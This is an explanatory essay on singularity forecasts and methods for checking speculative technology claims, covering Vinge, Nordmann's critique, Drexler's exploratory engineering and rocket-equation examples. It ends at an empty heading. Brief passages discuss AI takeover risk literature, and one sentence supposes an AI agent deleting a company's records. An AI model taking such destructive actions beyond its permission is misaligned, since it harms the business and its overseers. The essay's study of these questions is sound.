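# Political upheaval from a technological singularity, and how to assess technological futures without fantasy

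## What the singularity is, and the upheaval it is said to bring

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which machines surpass human intelligence and technology changes too fast for humans to predict or control. Many who expect one also expect it to overturn politics, through mass unemployment, a seizure of power by whoever owns the machines, revolt, or war between states racing to be first. Others expect an age of plenty in which people finally have the time and means to govern themselves. Mathematicians, computer scientists and novelists made the best-known forecasts, and they generally argued more carefully about the machines than about the governments.

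### From a remark to a forecast

The term "singularity" goes back to a conversation recalled by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam in 1958, in a published tribute to his friend John von Neumann, a pioneer of the electronic computer who had died the year before. The conversation was about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam's secondhand account is one sentence long and does not mention thinking machines. Vernor Vinge quoted it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and remarked that von Neumann still seemed to have normal progress in mind.

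I. J. Good, a British statistician and wartime codebreaker, brought machines into the idea of a singularity in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which each improvement in AI speeds the next. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000. His argument shows that better designs could follow one another, but not that they would come ever faster, since each improvement may also be harder to find than the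 one before.

Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, brought these ideas together at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, through computers, networks, close links between people and computers, or biology, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based the dates largely on how steadily computer hardware was improving. He had only an analogy for what would follow. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while people can run "what if" trials in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought minds that ran such trials even faster would leave people as far behind as people have left the animals.

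### Three meanings of one word

People now use "singularity" to mean at least three things. The first is accelerating change, in which technology and daily life change faster with each decade and no single invention is responsible. The second is Good's loop of self-improving machines. The third is a point in time beyond which prediction fails, whatever the cause.

Any of these could happen without the others. Change could accelerate for a century on cheap energy and better medicine without any machine redesigning itself. Machines could improve themselves slowly, over decades, while economists tracked the process. And prediction can fail for ordinary reasons unrelated to computers, as it did when few people in early 1914 foresaw the Europe of 1919.

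Vinge's essay joined all three, with superhuman intelligence as the cause, runaway speed as the effect and an "opaque wall across the future" as the consequence. Replying to critics in 1998, he reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years' progress and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He now treated great speed as a plausible side effect. He used "singularity" to mean a place where a smooth, simple model breaks down and a more complicated description has to replace it, not one where something becomes infinite, as the mathematical term suggests.

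Writers still confuse the meanings of "singularity". O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* attributes to von Neumann the idea of machines that improve their own design, but that idea is Good's and does not appear in Ulam's sentence. The error is small, but the meanings have different political consequences. Accelerating change strains legislatures and courts that work slowly. A self-improvement loop could give a decisive lead to the company or state that starts it. A prediction horizon only removes the grounds for forecasting, whether optimistic or pessimistic, and does not threaten any government.

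### Vinge's window and AI in December 2026

Vinge also suggested signs to watch for. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) expected that, if no singularity was coming, ever larger software projects would fail until demand for better hardware disappeared. In the 1998 replies, Vinge had described the opposite sign, that builders of very large systems would give up deterministic engineering for methods closer to biology and accept some unpredictability. The 1998 prediction has held up well. Developers now train their large models on data instead of programming their behaviour line by line, and demand for the hardware is enormous.

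As of December 2026, Vinge's window for the singularity has four years left. The strongest AI models work as agents, alone or in teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading laboratories, and in November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem open since 1859. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Yet leading models still fail at some things that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 of them on 544 simple questions, and the best five averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and close variants. No public system meets Vinge's (2010)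 standard of creatures that surpass people in every intellectual and creative dimension. Some industry leaders still say the singularity has begun. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said so in July 2026, but he described one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which is closer to accelerating change than to Vinge's event.

### The politics in the essay

Vinge gave politics only a few passages, but later writers have often returned to the same themes. In the first, he expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of employment, until truly productive work belonged to "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". He said that predictions of *true* technological unemployment would then finally come true. By "true" he meant lasting unemployment, which in 1998 he distinguished from jobs moving to new sectors. He also imagined rich and poor worlds side by side,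 perhaps city block by city block, with acute social strains. He did not say how people in the poor areas would respond, which is what a forecast of revolt most needs to explain.

In a second passage, about how bad the aftermath could be, Vinge repeated a joke he credited to Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, that governments with such technology might decide they no longer need citizens. Drexler was talking about machines that build things atom by atom, not about AI, but the idea also applies to any technology that does the work and fighting for which rulers now depend on their people.

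Vinge argued that regulation would not stop progress towards the singularity, even if every government understood the danger and feared it. Every advance in automation brings an "economic, military, even artistic" advantage so compelling that banning it only ensures that someone else gets there first. He thought safety rules built into the machines would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, and competitors would prefer the dangerous one. In 1998 he added the case that worried him most, in which two states with military programmes are each convinced that the first superintelligence will bring permanent victory. They spy on each other and take bigger and bigger risks in the final hours, which he thought might lead to a real extinction event.

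The argument about laws works against a ban that binds some competitors and leaves others free. It is weaker against a ban that every capable state wants and can enforce, because then it is unclear who the "someone else" would be. Vinge assumed that such enforcement must fail but did not show it. O'Sullivan, who lectures on technology and culture at University College Cork, thinks talk of inevitability hides the decisions and investments that make one future more likely than another, and serves the companies making them. The belief could serve those companies and still be correct. Vinge himself recognized the appeal of such talk, noting in 1998 that many of the most successful ideologies had paired "this is good" with "this is inevitable", whether or not the claims were true.

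He raised another worry, which came from a reader of his draft. If superhuman intelligence came from enhancing individual people, it would create "a rather sinister elite" with all of humanity's evolved tendency toward deadly competition.

### The hopeful version

Optimists think democracy would gain from the same automation that others expect to destroy it. In their view, if machines do the work, goods become cheap, nobody has to work most of their waking hours in order to live, and citizens have time for public affairs.

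In Vinge's 1993 essay, the best outcome is a golden age in which people become their own successors and those who stay unaltered receive "benign treatment". This hope rests on the kindness of the more powerful and involves little democracy. Vinge's notes for a 2010 talk, *Power to the people!*, are more political (Vinge, 2010). He thought cheap, ubiquitous networks might support a "broad populism" of tens of millions to billions of people, which would reward constructive participation and build ties between groups that otherwise disliked each other. His main evidence was Wikipedia, which he would once have expected vandals to cripple. He also warned that breaking things is always easier than making them, and that governments that wall off their networks might breed a nationalistic populism in some large country, which could then dominate the governments that had encouraged it.

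Wikipedia is a success, but it doesn't have to collect taxes or command an army, as a government does. The hopeful version also leaves out politics. Even if there is plenty to share, somebody still has to decide who gets it.

### Predicting the politics of the unpredictable

All of these forecasts face the same difficulty. Vinge wrote in 2007 that events beyond the singularity are as unimaginable to people as opera is to a flatworm, and that long-term thinking therefore becomes impractical almost by definition. If he is right, nobody can predict whether the singularity would bring tyranny or renewed democracy.

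In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records that thirteen did, that Vinge replied, and that an open debate followed for two weeks on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the thirteen, pointed out that calling the aftermath "unpredictable" implies that we can know nothing about it. Anyone who believed that would have no reason to try to steer the event, since no action could have foreseeable results. Bostrom thought some things were foreseeable. If many independent agents compete after a singularity, economic rationality should make part of their behaviour predictable.

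This argument relies on selection. Where resources are scarce, agents that waste them lose ground to agents that don't, so eventually the survivors are mostly good at getting and using resources. We can predict this without understanding what they think. Another participant, Hal Finney, gave the example of a butterfly, which has no idea what goes on in a human mind but evades a person trying to catch it well enough through its habit of avoiding large animals.

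Hanson had already made a more general case on the same list that July, in a message headed *Re: The Singularity*. He argued that human insight would still be relevant after a singularity, since the best banking experts know things that bear on banking after it and people who understand art know things that bear on its art. In his view, knowledge of the future declines gradually, with no point beyond which people know nothing.

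This answer depends on competition, which constrains behaviour only if there are several agents with conflicting aims and limited resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who welcomed the singularity more warmly than anyone else in the discussion, doubted that any of these conditions would last. Bostrom himself suspected that there might not be several competitors. Even if the conditions hold, an observer may be able to predict from selection that the surviving agents will seek energy and materials, but not whether a given parliament will still meet. Vinge replied that his intuition still favoured unknowability, but that over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a more level-headed view, similar to Hanson's, increasingly plausible.

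Most of the political upheaval in these forecasts would happen in the run-up to the singularity. Vinge said in 2010 that people knew no more about life after the singularity than when he wrote his essay, but that the run-up to it "should be a more tractable question". Mass unemployment, an arms race, and a government that decides it can do without its citizens all involve human beings acting through existing institutions, before anything has passed beyond human understanding. An assessor can therefore examine such claims with the ordinary evidence of economics and history.

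### Political upheaval, and four grades of possibility

Political upheaval means a change, within a few years, in who governs or by what rules, made outside ordinary constitutional procedure or under pressure that such procedure cannot contain. A coup is a clear example. A parliament that votes away its own powers while soldiers stand outside the building also counts, even if the vote is legal in form. A landslide election does not count, and neither does a constitutional amendment passed in the usual way, however radical. Mass unemployment might cause an upheaval but is not one itself, and forecasters who predict unemployment often go on to assume upheaval without noticing that this is a second prediction.

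Four words that people use loosely also need fixed meanings. An outcome is *possible* if natural law allows it, and *feasible* if people could build what it requires. It is *plausible* if a causal story that fits what is already known leads to it, and *probable* to the degree that someone has stated a numerical chance for it. A worldwide ban on superhuman AI, for example, is possible because no law of nature forbids it. It is feasible if inspectors could build the means to detect a secret project, and plausible if someone can explain why rival states would keep to it. People who quote Vinge as having shown that a ban is impossible overstate his argument about competition, which is only a reason to doubt that a ban is plausible.

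The same mistake occurs in the other direction. The physicist Michael Nielsen, another of Hanson's thirteen, noticed that many believers in the singularity assumed technology will achieve whatever physics allows. He stated this as a separate hypothesis and doubted it. In everyday speech, "probable" means "more likely than not", but a 3% chance is also a probability, and it can be a large one for the fall of a government.

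## Breaking a vision of the future into claims that can be checked

A forecast of political upheaval usually makes several claims in one sentence, and some may be much better supported than others. This test claim is an example: "If AI can do most paid work by 2035, at least one long-established democracy will lose its constitutional government by 2045." The machines could be feasible and the unemployment plausible while the fall of the democracy is no more than possible, but a reader who accepts the part about machines can easily become just as confident about the part about government. Philosophers of technology worked on this problem in the 2000s, when the exciting technology was nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Their methods also work for AI, with some corrections.

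### If and then

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) described a pattern of argument that he found throughout the ethics of new technology. An if-and-then argument begins with a technology that might come about and ends with a consequence that people have to deal with now. Partway through, the person making the argument drops the "if" and treats the possible technology as certain.

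In one of Nordmann's examples, if doctors could stop people from ageing, society would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. Nordmann accepts that statement, and anyone can do so without believing that the treatment will ever exist. In the shortened version, a person who doubts that research can defeat ageing in any relevant time is already complicit in murder, so everyone has a duty to support the research. Nordmann quotes nobody who went quite that far. Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner for research on ageing, came closest when he said he saw no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing.

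If-and-then arguments contain a simple logical mistake. "If P, then Q" can be true whether or not P ever happens, and adding that P is possible shows only that Q is possible too. The conclusion "we must act on Q now" also requires premises about how likely P is, how bad Q would be and what preparation would cost, and if-and-then arguments leave these out.

Nordmann also gives a more political example. If molecular manufacturing, which would build goods atom by atom, were achievable within 20 to 50 years, people would need to prepare now for global abundance and reorganise their economies. Hopeful arguments about the singularity have the same form. Nordmann contrasts such arguments with the response to global warming. The public and politicians first became convinced that the trend was real, or at least highly plausible, without assuming any scientific breakthrough, and then looked for ways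 to slow it.

### Credulity, attention and intelligibility

Nordmann's first complaint is that these arguments rest on credulity, because writers treat the fact that people are predicting something as evidence that it will happen. He cites a 2006 Guardian article that predicted routine brain implants within thirty years. The article defended this forecast against the suspicion that it was far-fetched by calling it the most conservative of several scenarios, without input from cognitive scientists or medical researchers.

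The draft minutes of a workshop on links between brains and computers gave him another example. Paralysed patients could spell out words through such a link at 2 bits a minute in 2002 and at 40 bits, or about five letters, four years later. The minutes suggested that at "a similar rate of progress" the link might match natural speech by 2020. That forecast depends on what "a similar rate" means. If the speed rises by the same amount each year, it reaches about 170 bits a minute in 2020, or some twenty letters. If it multiplies by twenty every four years, it passes 1.4 million bits. Ordinary speech, at roughly 150 words a minute, lies between these figures and far from both, and two measurements are too few to show which pattern progress will follow. The forecast could still come true, but the trend gives little reason to expect it.

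Nordmann also argues that ethicists have limited attention, and that time spent on incredible futures takes away from time spent on the present. While they discussed machines that read thoughts, surgeons were already implanting electrodes that can change a patient's mood at the flick of a switch. This argument assumes that the ethicists would otherwise have worked on present problems. Nordmann gives examples of neglected subjects but doesn't measure how ethicists spent their time, and someone who enjoys thinking about mind-reading machines might not have studied electrodes instead.

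Nordmann's remaining objection is that the questions are unintelligible. People who ask whether an enhanced humanity would be better off can judge only by their present values, yet the question assumes that those values will no longer hold. Nordmann asks whether humanity would gain if more people were like Gandhi or Martin Luther King, and he finds no standpoint from which anyone could tell. His objection resembles Vinge's wall across the future, but it concerns ethics instead of prediction. It is a serious objection to questions about life after a singularity but a weak one to the test claim, because the voters and judges of 2045 will mostly be people alive today, and we understand well enough what it would mean for them to lose their constitution.

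### Reality checks

In 2003, researchers at the University of Toronto warned that ethics was lagging behind the science of nanotechnology. In *Mind the gap revisited* (2009), Nordmann and Arie Rip, who studies science and technology policy, argued that ethics had instead moved ahead of the science. They called for "reality checks" on what people were promising.

Scenarios about implants that read thoughts, for example, depend on linguistics and cognitive psychology advancing as fast as sensors do, although progress in those fields tends to be much slower. They also leave out the brain's adaptation to an implant, which may shift the functions the device was meant to track to other parts of the brain. Promises about medicine have a similar gap, because collecting more data improves diagnosis only if somebody has established how the data relate to a disease. The advances in sensors are real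 in both cases, but the forecasts also depend on steps that were overlooked.

Nordmann and Rip also wanted ethicists to debate particular nanotechnologies rather than nanotechnology in general, since antibacterial surfaces and smaller semiconductors raise different questions. They noted that few people have any incentive to check a promise or hold anyone to it. According to *Against nanoethics*, a blog post about a meeting with Nordmann, he wanted historians and statisticians to examine the thesis of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who predicts a singularity, that technology grows exponentially. He also wanted a scientific academy to report on whether molecular manufacturing is a real possibility. Exploratory engineering, which uses known physics and conservative design to show the minimum a technology could do, can answer part of the question about molecular manufacturing.

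### Replies in defence of speculation

Some ethicists defended speculation on the grounds that an unlikely disaster can deserve more preparation than a likely nuisance. They argued that a rule admitting only credible futures would exclude some of the most important questions and leave research without ethical guidance. They thought people should discuss whatever matters most, however speculative it is. In a collection on nanoethics, the editors had similarly argued that raising an irrelevant concern is less harmful than being caught unprepared. Nordmann and Rip replied that this ignores other ethical questions that the same effort could address and that may be more important.

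The defenders are right that a low probability alone is no reason to ignore a grave outcome, but their argument needs some idea of what the probability is. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) points out that "risk" usually means probability multiplied by impact, which is a problem when the probability is unknown. An outcome a thousand times worse than another deserves equal attention if it is a thousandth as likely, but only a thousandth as much if it is a millionth as likely. An assessor may be unable to tell which case applies to a machine that nobody has built. The argument from stakes is therefore a reason to check the premises of frightening forecasts, which is close to what Nordmann and Rip had asked for.

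The philosopher Armin Grunwald tried to give speculation a proper place by distinguishing applied ethics from an exploratory philosophy of technology. He argued that people must examine how well founded their assumptions about the future are before they base ethical conclusions on them. Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink (2011), in *Assessing Expectations*, report that Grunwald found the phrase "reality check" misleading but agreed on the need for criteria that separate mere speculation from more plausible futures. The phrase is awkward because nobody can compare a forecast with events that have not happened yet, but an assessor can check the present evidence for each assumption.

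Nordmann's position allows this kind of exploration, because he sees nothing wrong with far-fetched thought experiments as long as nobody mistakes them for foresight. To the same end, *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* proposes two working rules, that authors should acknowledge when their work is speculative and that they should state which values they take for granted. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* interprets the criticism as aimed at attempts to assess specific consequences of a concrete technology very early in its development, rather than at speculation in general. The test claim, with its two dates and its verdict on a constitution, comes close to that description, although the technology is no longer at such an early stage.

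### Feasibility, use and desirability

Lucivero and colleagues thought that checking only the technology would miss much of what an expectation contains. One of their examples is a "fertility chip" from the University of Twente in the Netherlands. The chip can count sperm cells as they flow through a channel past electrodes, because each cell briefly changes the electrical resistance. The university's announcement made three kinds of claims: that the chip would work reliably (feasibility), that men would test themselves at home and hear the result from a gynaecologist (use), and that the chip would spare men embarrassment and save insurers money (desirability).

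Each kind of claim calls for different evidence. Lucivero and colleagues suggest checking feasibility by going from the press release to the laboratory, where researchers talk to colleagues and their doubts are still visible. The chip could count cells, for instance, but its makers had not yet established whether it could measure the cells' movement and shape, which also affect fertility. To check use, the assessor writes out the scene the designers have in mind, asking how a man gets the chip, how often he must repeat the test and what the doctor does when he brings it in. People who know the practice then look for steps that would not work. They may also think of uses the engineers did not plan, such as testing bulls for sale.

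Forecasters often overestimate what a device will do, but in their claims about desirability they tend to underestimate how much morals will change, because they assume that people will keep wanting what they want now. The contraceptive pill, as Lucivero and colleagues recall, contributed to the emancipation of women. It also contributed to the emancipation of homosexuals by cutting the link between sex and procreation, on which much of the moral condemnation of homosexuality rested. Many forecasters of revolt likewise assume that people without jobs in 2045 will feel as people without jobs felt in the 1930s, though a society in which few people work might attach less shame to unemployment, or more.

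The same approach involves asking who is making a claim, to whom and why. Scientists speaking in public simplify for their audience, and they may depend on it for funding. Lucivero and colleagues call a statement plausible when a particular audience finds it credible. This is a weaker standard than requiring a causal story that fits what is already known, because an audience can believe too easily. They partly make up for this by consulting more kinds of experts and users, and by comparing the claim with the history of earlier technologies.

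### Checking the critics

Nordmann's paper is now almost twenty years old, and two of its cases concern AI, so we can see how his filter would have performed. In the case of machine agency, his if-and-then arguments included the claim that if machines increasingly act on their own, criminal law must change so that courts can hold the machines themselves responsible. The "if" has largely come true, since AI agents are now widely used and carry out long tasks without a person approving each step.

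Even so, the "then" does not follow. When an agent deletes a company's records, a court can ask who built it, who set it to work and who should have supervised it, without deciding whether a machine can be guilty. Ethicists probably lost little by ignoring the punishment of machines in 2007, but ignoring machine agency altogether would have been a bigger mistake, because dividing responsibility among the developer, owner and user of a machine that acts alone is hard, and lawyers could have used the years of preparation. Nordmann's filter is good for rejecting a bad conclusion, but people who use it risk dismissing the subject as well.

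The related debate over whether robots could have moral standing has also been called far-fetched. *Speculating About Robot Moral Standing* describes how David Gunkel, who writes on robot rights, replies that ethics is supposed to test the limits of existing moral positions. That is a good reason to explore the question, though not yet a reason to draft a law.

Nordmann's other example looks weaker now. In 2006, Nick Bostrom wrote that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI makes "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Nordmann thought Bostrom had gone from uncertainty to treating both outcomes as equally likely, and he called the prospect incredible. But Bostrom had concluded only that it was important to consider human-level AI. With more than twenty years left until 2050, AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. It does not yet match humans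 in every respect, but considering that possibility in 2006 would have been worthwhile. Assessing only what seems credible at the time can exclude the developments that matter most.

Nordmann also praised patience, by which he meant entering a debate only when a technology presents an actual problem, as ethicists did with the toxicity of nanoparticles. Whether patience is enough depends on what people can still do once the problem has appeared. It may well be enough for liability, because courts can start from existing rules for products and employers, and a legislature can change those rules after a bad case. A seizure of power is different, since it may remove the courts and the legislature that would have responded. Even when those institutions survive, a technology is harder to shape once it has settled into use, which is the reason Lucivero and colleagues give for assessing technologies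 early. Patience is therefore a poor policy for some of the most speculative forecasts, which assessors have to investigate without treating them as established.

### Hidden assumptions in the debate about AI

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for unstated assumptions in academic work on existential risk from AI, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently takes away its control over its future. In September 2024 they searched two large academic databases and found 233 items. Removing duplicates and papers that did not fit left 81, and at least two of the three researchers read each one.

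Many of these papers define advanced AI by comparing it with people, or by inner states such as consciousness. They then often switch from discussing AI to discussing "artificial general intelligence" without clearly explaining how one would become the other. Calculated dates and probabilities are also common. Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and Turchin gives a 5% chance of general AI within a few years. Yet hardly any of the papers discuss the chips, investment, ownership or politics on which the growth of AI depends. Thorstad is an exception, arguing that hardware growth is slowing and that research is yielding less for the same effort. If he is right, a self-improvement loop would run into limits that most of the other papers do not mention.

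These arguments have gaps, but their conclusions may still be true. The necessary chips and money may be available, and so far they mostly have been. Bareis and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they call the futures in these papers "wishful worries" more than plausible trajectories. They also suggest that numbers make a forecast seem precise and authoritative, which is probably true, but they did not test this on readers. They acknowledge that the databases do not contain every scientific view and that much of the debate about AI risk takes place outside peer-reviewed journals.

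Their checklist is still useful. It includes questions about whether a forecast relies on benchmarks (standard tests on which AI systems compete), whether it considers economic and political conditions, and whether its author has something to gain. A company can profit from a frightening forecast or a reassuring one. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, observes that leading AI companies warn of catastrophe and then argue that only prominent firms with strong internal controls should be licensed to build the most advanced systems. But *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, which also builds AI, as a sceptic who wanted attention to go to current problems. Knowing the speaker's interest helps a reader decide which claims to check more closely, but it cannot show that a claim is false.

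Much of Grba's essay is about the science fiction, religious longing and money behind speculation on AI, and it has the same limitation, but two of its points concern the forecasts themselves. Nobody has a definition of intelligence precise enough to measure a machine's progress, and a singularity would be unique, so forecasters have no earlier cases against which to calibrate their predictions. Claims about work and government are easier to check, because observers can describe what a job requires and count the democracies that have failed. Grba concludes that scrutiny should be sceptical but open to breakthroughs, which is a fair standard for both sides.

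### A procedure

These arguments suggest how to take a forecast apart:

1. Write the forecast as a sentence with a date and an outcome that a stranger could check.
2. Find each place where one event is supposed to lead to another, and split the forecast there, until every part could be true while the next is false.
3. Decide whether each part concerns what people can build, how they will use it or what they will want. Ask people who know that subject.
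4. Find out who made the claim, to whom and for what purpose.
5. Write down what would count against each part before looking at the evidence. Afterwards it is too easy to explain a failure away.

The test claim has dates, but its terms are vague. "Most paid work" could refer to jobs, hours or wages. If it refers to hours, AI can do most paid work once it can match people on quality and cost in the tasks that filled more than half of all paid hours in 2025. Fixing the year keeps the threshold from changing as new kinds of jobs appear. A long-established democracy can be a country that has chosen its government by election for at least fifty years. It loses its constitutional government if its rulers hold power by means the constitution forbids, and no court, parliament or election removes them within a year. Other definitions could be reasonable, but whoever tests the claim has to choose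 its definitions in advance.

The claim is also conditional. If AI cannot do most paid work by 2035, we cannot test the claim by what happens to democracies. As worded, it would also come true if AI met the condition and a democracy then fell in 2041 over a border war unrelated to AI. Anyone who makes the claim presumably means that AI would cause the fall. That explanation has four steps: AI becomes able to do the work, employers and governments adopt it, those in power come to depend less on citizens, and the constitutional checks on them fail.

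The story needs all four links. If one of them fails, that counts against this story, but a democratic government could still fall in another way, such as through a war between states racing to build the first superintelligence.

### What would count against each link

The claim about AI's ability is one of feasibility, and failure at whole jobs would count against it. Benchmarks mostly test pieces of work under tidy conditions, and Bareis and colleagues warn against inferring general ability from them. Suppose that in 2035 the systems with the best scores still cannot wire an old house, care for a frail patient through the night or keep a firm's accounts for a year unless a person steps in. If jobs like these make up at least half of paid hours, the claim has failed. Before then, it would be early evidence against the claim if scores kept rising for several years while the share of whole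 jobs that AI can do stayed flat. Slow sales of AI are only weak evidence about ability, since employers may hold back for other reasons.

Adoption depends on how people use the machines, so it helps to write out the scene, as with the fertility chip. Somebody has to sign the building certificate, and somebody has to pay if the building falls down. An insurer may refuse to cover work that no human engineer has inspected. Evidence against this link would be occupations in which AI has matched people at a lower cost for several years, yet the hours people work have hardly fallen. One or two such occupations would prove little, but if they were typical, the forecast would fail at this step even though its claim about ability was correct.

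The next link, which forecasters often assume without stating, is that automation makes governments less dependent on their citizens. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and the army, and all of that could continue after most firms had automated. It would count against this link if heavily automated countries still raised most of their revenue from people's wages and spending, if a general strike could still force a government to give way, or if an army still could not act when its soldiers refused. If the people whom machines replace find paid work that machines do not do, they will keep earning and paying tax, and the state will still need them even if their old jobs are fully automated.

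Constitutional checks will not necessarily fail when a government depends less on its citizens' labour. Evidence against such a link would be a government that could manage without that labour but still obeys when it loses an election or a court case. Pensioners in rich democracies offer weak evidence that this can happen, since they keep their votes and usually their pensions even though the state does not depend on their work. The evidence is weak because pensioners live among workers and soldiers who are their children and who expect to retire in turn. Nobody knows whether the protection would last if hardly anyone worked.

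If a long-established democracy falls by 2045, the assessor still has to find out whether machine labour contributed. Evidence that it did might be orders that officers refused and machines carried out. Citizens whose values had changed might instead vote for a lawful amendment that leaves most decisions to machines. Many people today would call that the end of democracy, but it would not make the test claim true, because no ruler would have broken the constitution.

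## Checking whether the technology could exist

The test claim depends on machines that nobody has built, so an assessor has to ask whether anyone could build them. The engineer Eric Drexler developed a method for answering such questions in the 1980s, and used it to argue that molecular manufacturing is feasible. The method works very well for rockets, less well for molecular manufacturing and poorly for AI.

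### Possible, achievable, desirable

In *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), an updated edition of his 1986 book, Drexler asks what is possible, achievable and desirable. Natural law limits what is possible. What people can achieve within those limits depends on where they start and on competition, because rival firms and armies keep choosing whatever works better. What is desirable depends on people's hopes and fears, which differ. Drexler's "achievable" is close to "feasible", and Nordmann likewise separated physical from technical possibility.

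Drexler thinks competition makes advances that improve life or add to military power virtually unstoppable, and concludes that technology will end up close to the limits of physics unless that competition stops. He compares this to a race in which the finish line is known but the runners' route and speed are not. But some things that physics allows may never be worth their cost. Concorde carried passengers faster than sound for 27 years, and when it retired in 2003, airlines had no supersonic aircraft to replace it.

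### Exploratory engineering

Exploratory engineering deals with the first question and part of the second. The engineer starts from well-tested physics, chooses a design whose parts are well understood, and leaves wide safety margins. The engineer then claims only a lower bound on how well a future machine could perform, because later engineers will probably find better designs.

Margins make it possible to reach firm conclusions from rough numbers. In Drexler's example, suppose the stress in a suspension bridge's cable is somewhere between 300 and 500 megapascals, and the cable breaks somewhere above 1,000. The designer knows neither figure exactly but can still conclude that the bridge will stand. A design only has to work well enough under particular conditions, whereas a scientific theory has to be right wherever it applies. Similarly, when Voyager's cameras were still only designs, scientists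 could predict how sharp their pictures of Saturn's rings would be, but not what the pictures would show.

The method requires mature science. *Theoretical Applied Science* excludes wormholes because the theory behind them is too new. It also excludes dramatic improvements in long-range weather forecasting, because those would require a scientific advance, not just better engineering.

### Reaching orbit on paper

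Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published his work on space rockets in 1903, 54 years before the first satellite. The historian Patrick McCray, in *The Once & Future Nano King* (2013), notes that he and other early space pioneers worked much as Drexler did. Tsiolkovsky's equation gives the speed a rocket can gain by burning its fuel:

Δv = v_e ln(m0/m1)

Here Δv is the gain in speed, v_e is the exhaust speed, m0 is the rocket's mass at the start and m1 is its mass when the fuel has run out. Because of the logarithm, each equal gain in speed multiplies the required starting mass by the same factor.

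A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.8 kilometres a second. A rocket needs roughly another 1.6 to overcome gravity and air resistance, for a total of about 9.4. If it burns kerosene with liquid oxygen, the exhaust leaves at about 3 kilometres a second. By the rocket equation, the rocket's mass at lift-off must then be e^(9.4/3), or about 23, times its mass once the propellant is gone, so everything except the propellant must weigh less than 5% of the total at lift-off. If the tanks and engines make up a tenth of the fuelled rocket, this ratio can't exceed 10 even with no cargo, and the rocket can't reach orbit in a single stage.

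The solution is to drop the empty tanks on the way. If two stages each provide half the speed, each burn needs a ratio of only 4.8. On the same assumption about tanks and engines, the whole rocket weighs about 70 tonnes at lift-off for every tonne it puts into orbit, and a third stage reduces this to about 46. The conclusion holds even with a margin for error. If tanks and engines turn out 50% heavier than assumed, a three-stage rocket can still reach orbit, with a lift-off weight of about 75 tonnes for every tonne it puts there.

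The equation alone could not prove this, since the engineer also needs figures for the exhaust and the structure. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* quotes Drexler as saying that engineers in the early twentieth century could already estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures reasonably well, but lacked the skills and techniques to build them.

Nobody could have predicted from this arithmetic that the first satellite would fly in 1957, that a missile programme would pay for the rocket, or that the launch would alarm the American public. Drexler admits that forecasts of dates and costs generally fail. The space shuttle was clearly possible, for example, but predictions of its cost were wrong by billions of dollars, and predictions of its first launch were wrong by several years.

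### The Wright Flyer and the rocket belt

A crude first machine can be good evidence if there is a reason to expect it to improve. In *Not even wrong*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans compares two machines that looked like expensive toys. The Wright brothers' Flyer managed about 200 metres, and the Bell Rocket Belt, worn on the pilot's back, flew for 21 seconds. Nothing in principle stopped the Flyer from improving quickly, and six years later Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel. The belt burned almost a litre of fuel a second, so Evans estimates that a half-hour flight would need nearly two tonnes of it.

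The belt looks even worse under Tsiolkovsky's equation, which accounts for the weight of the fuel it has not yet burned. Hovering takes 9.8 metres a second of Δv every second, or 17.7 kilometres a second over half an hour, nearly twice what it takes to reach orbit. Even with hydrogen and oxygen, which give an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second, the pilot, belt and fuel would have to weigh 55 times as much at takeoff as at landing. Evans points out that people knew in 1962 that the belt had no future. The calculation rules out long flights by rocket belt but not personal flight by other means, since a jet engine takes in air and doesn't have to carry all the mass it throws backwards.

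Evans concludes that "people laughed at the Wrights too" and "it doesn't work" are equally useless as arguments. A forecaster needs a theory of why a machine will or will not get better. Sometimes the theory identifies a missing part but not when it will arrive. In the late nineteenth century, the inventor Hiram Maxim thought he had solved every problem of flight except finding a light enough engine. The steam engine never became light enough.

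### Molecular manufacturing on paper

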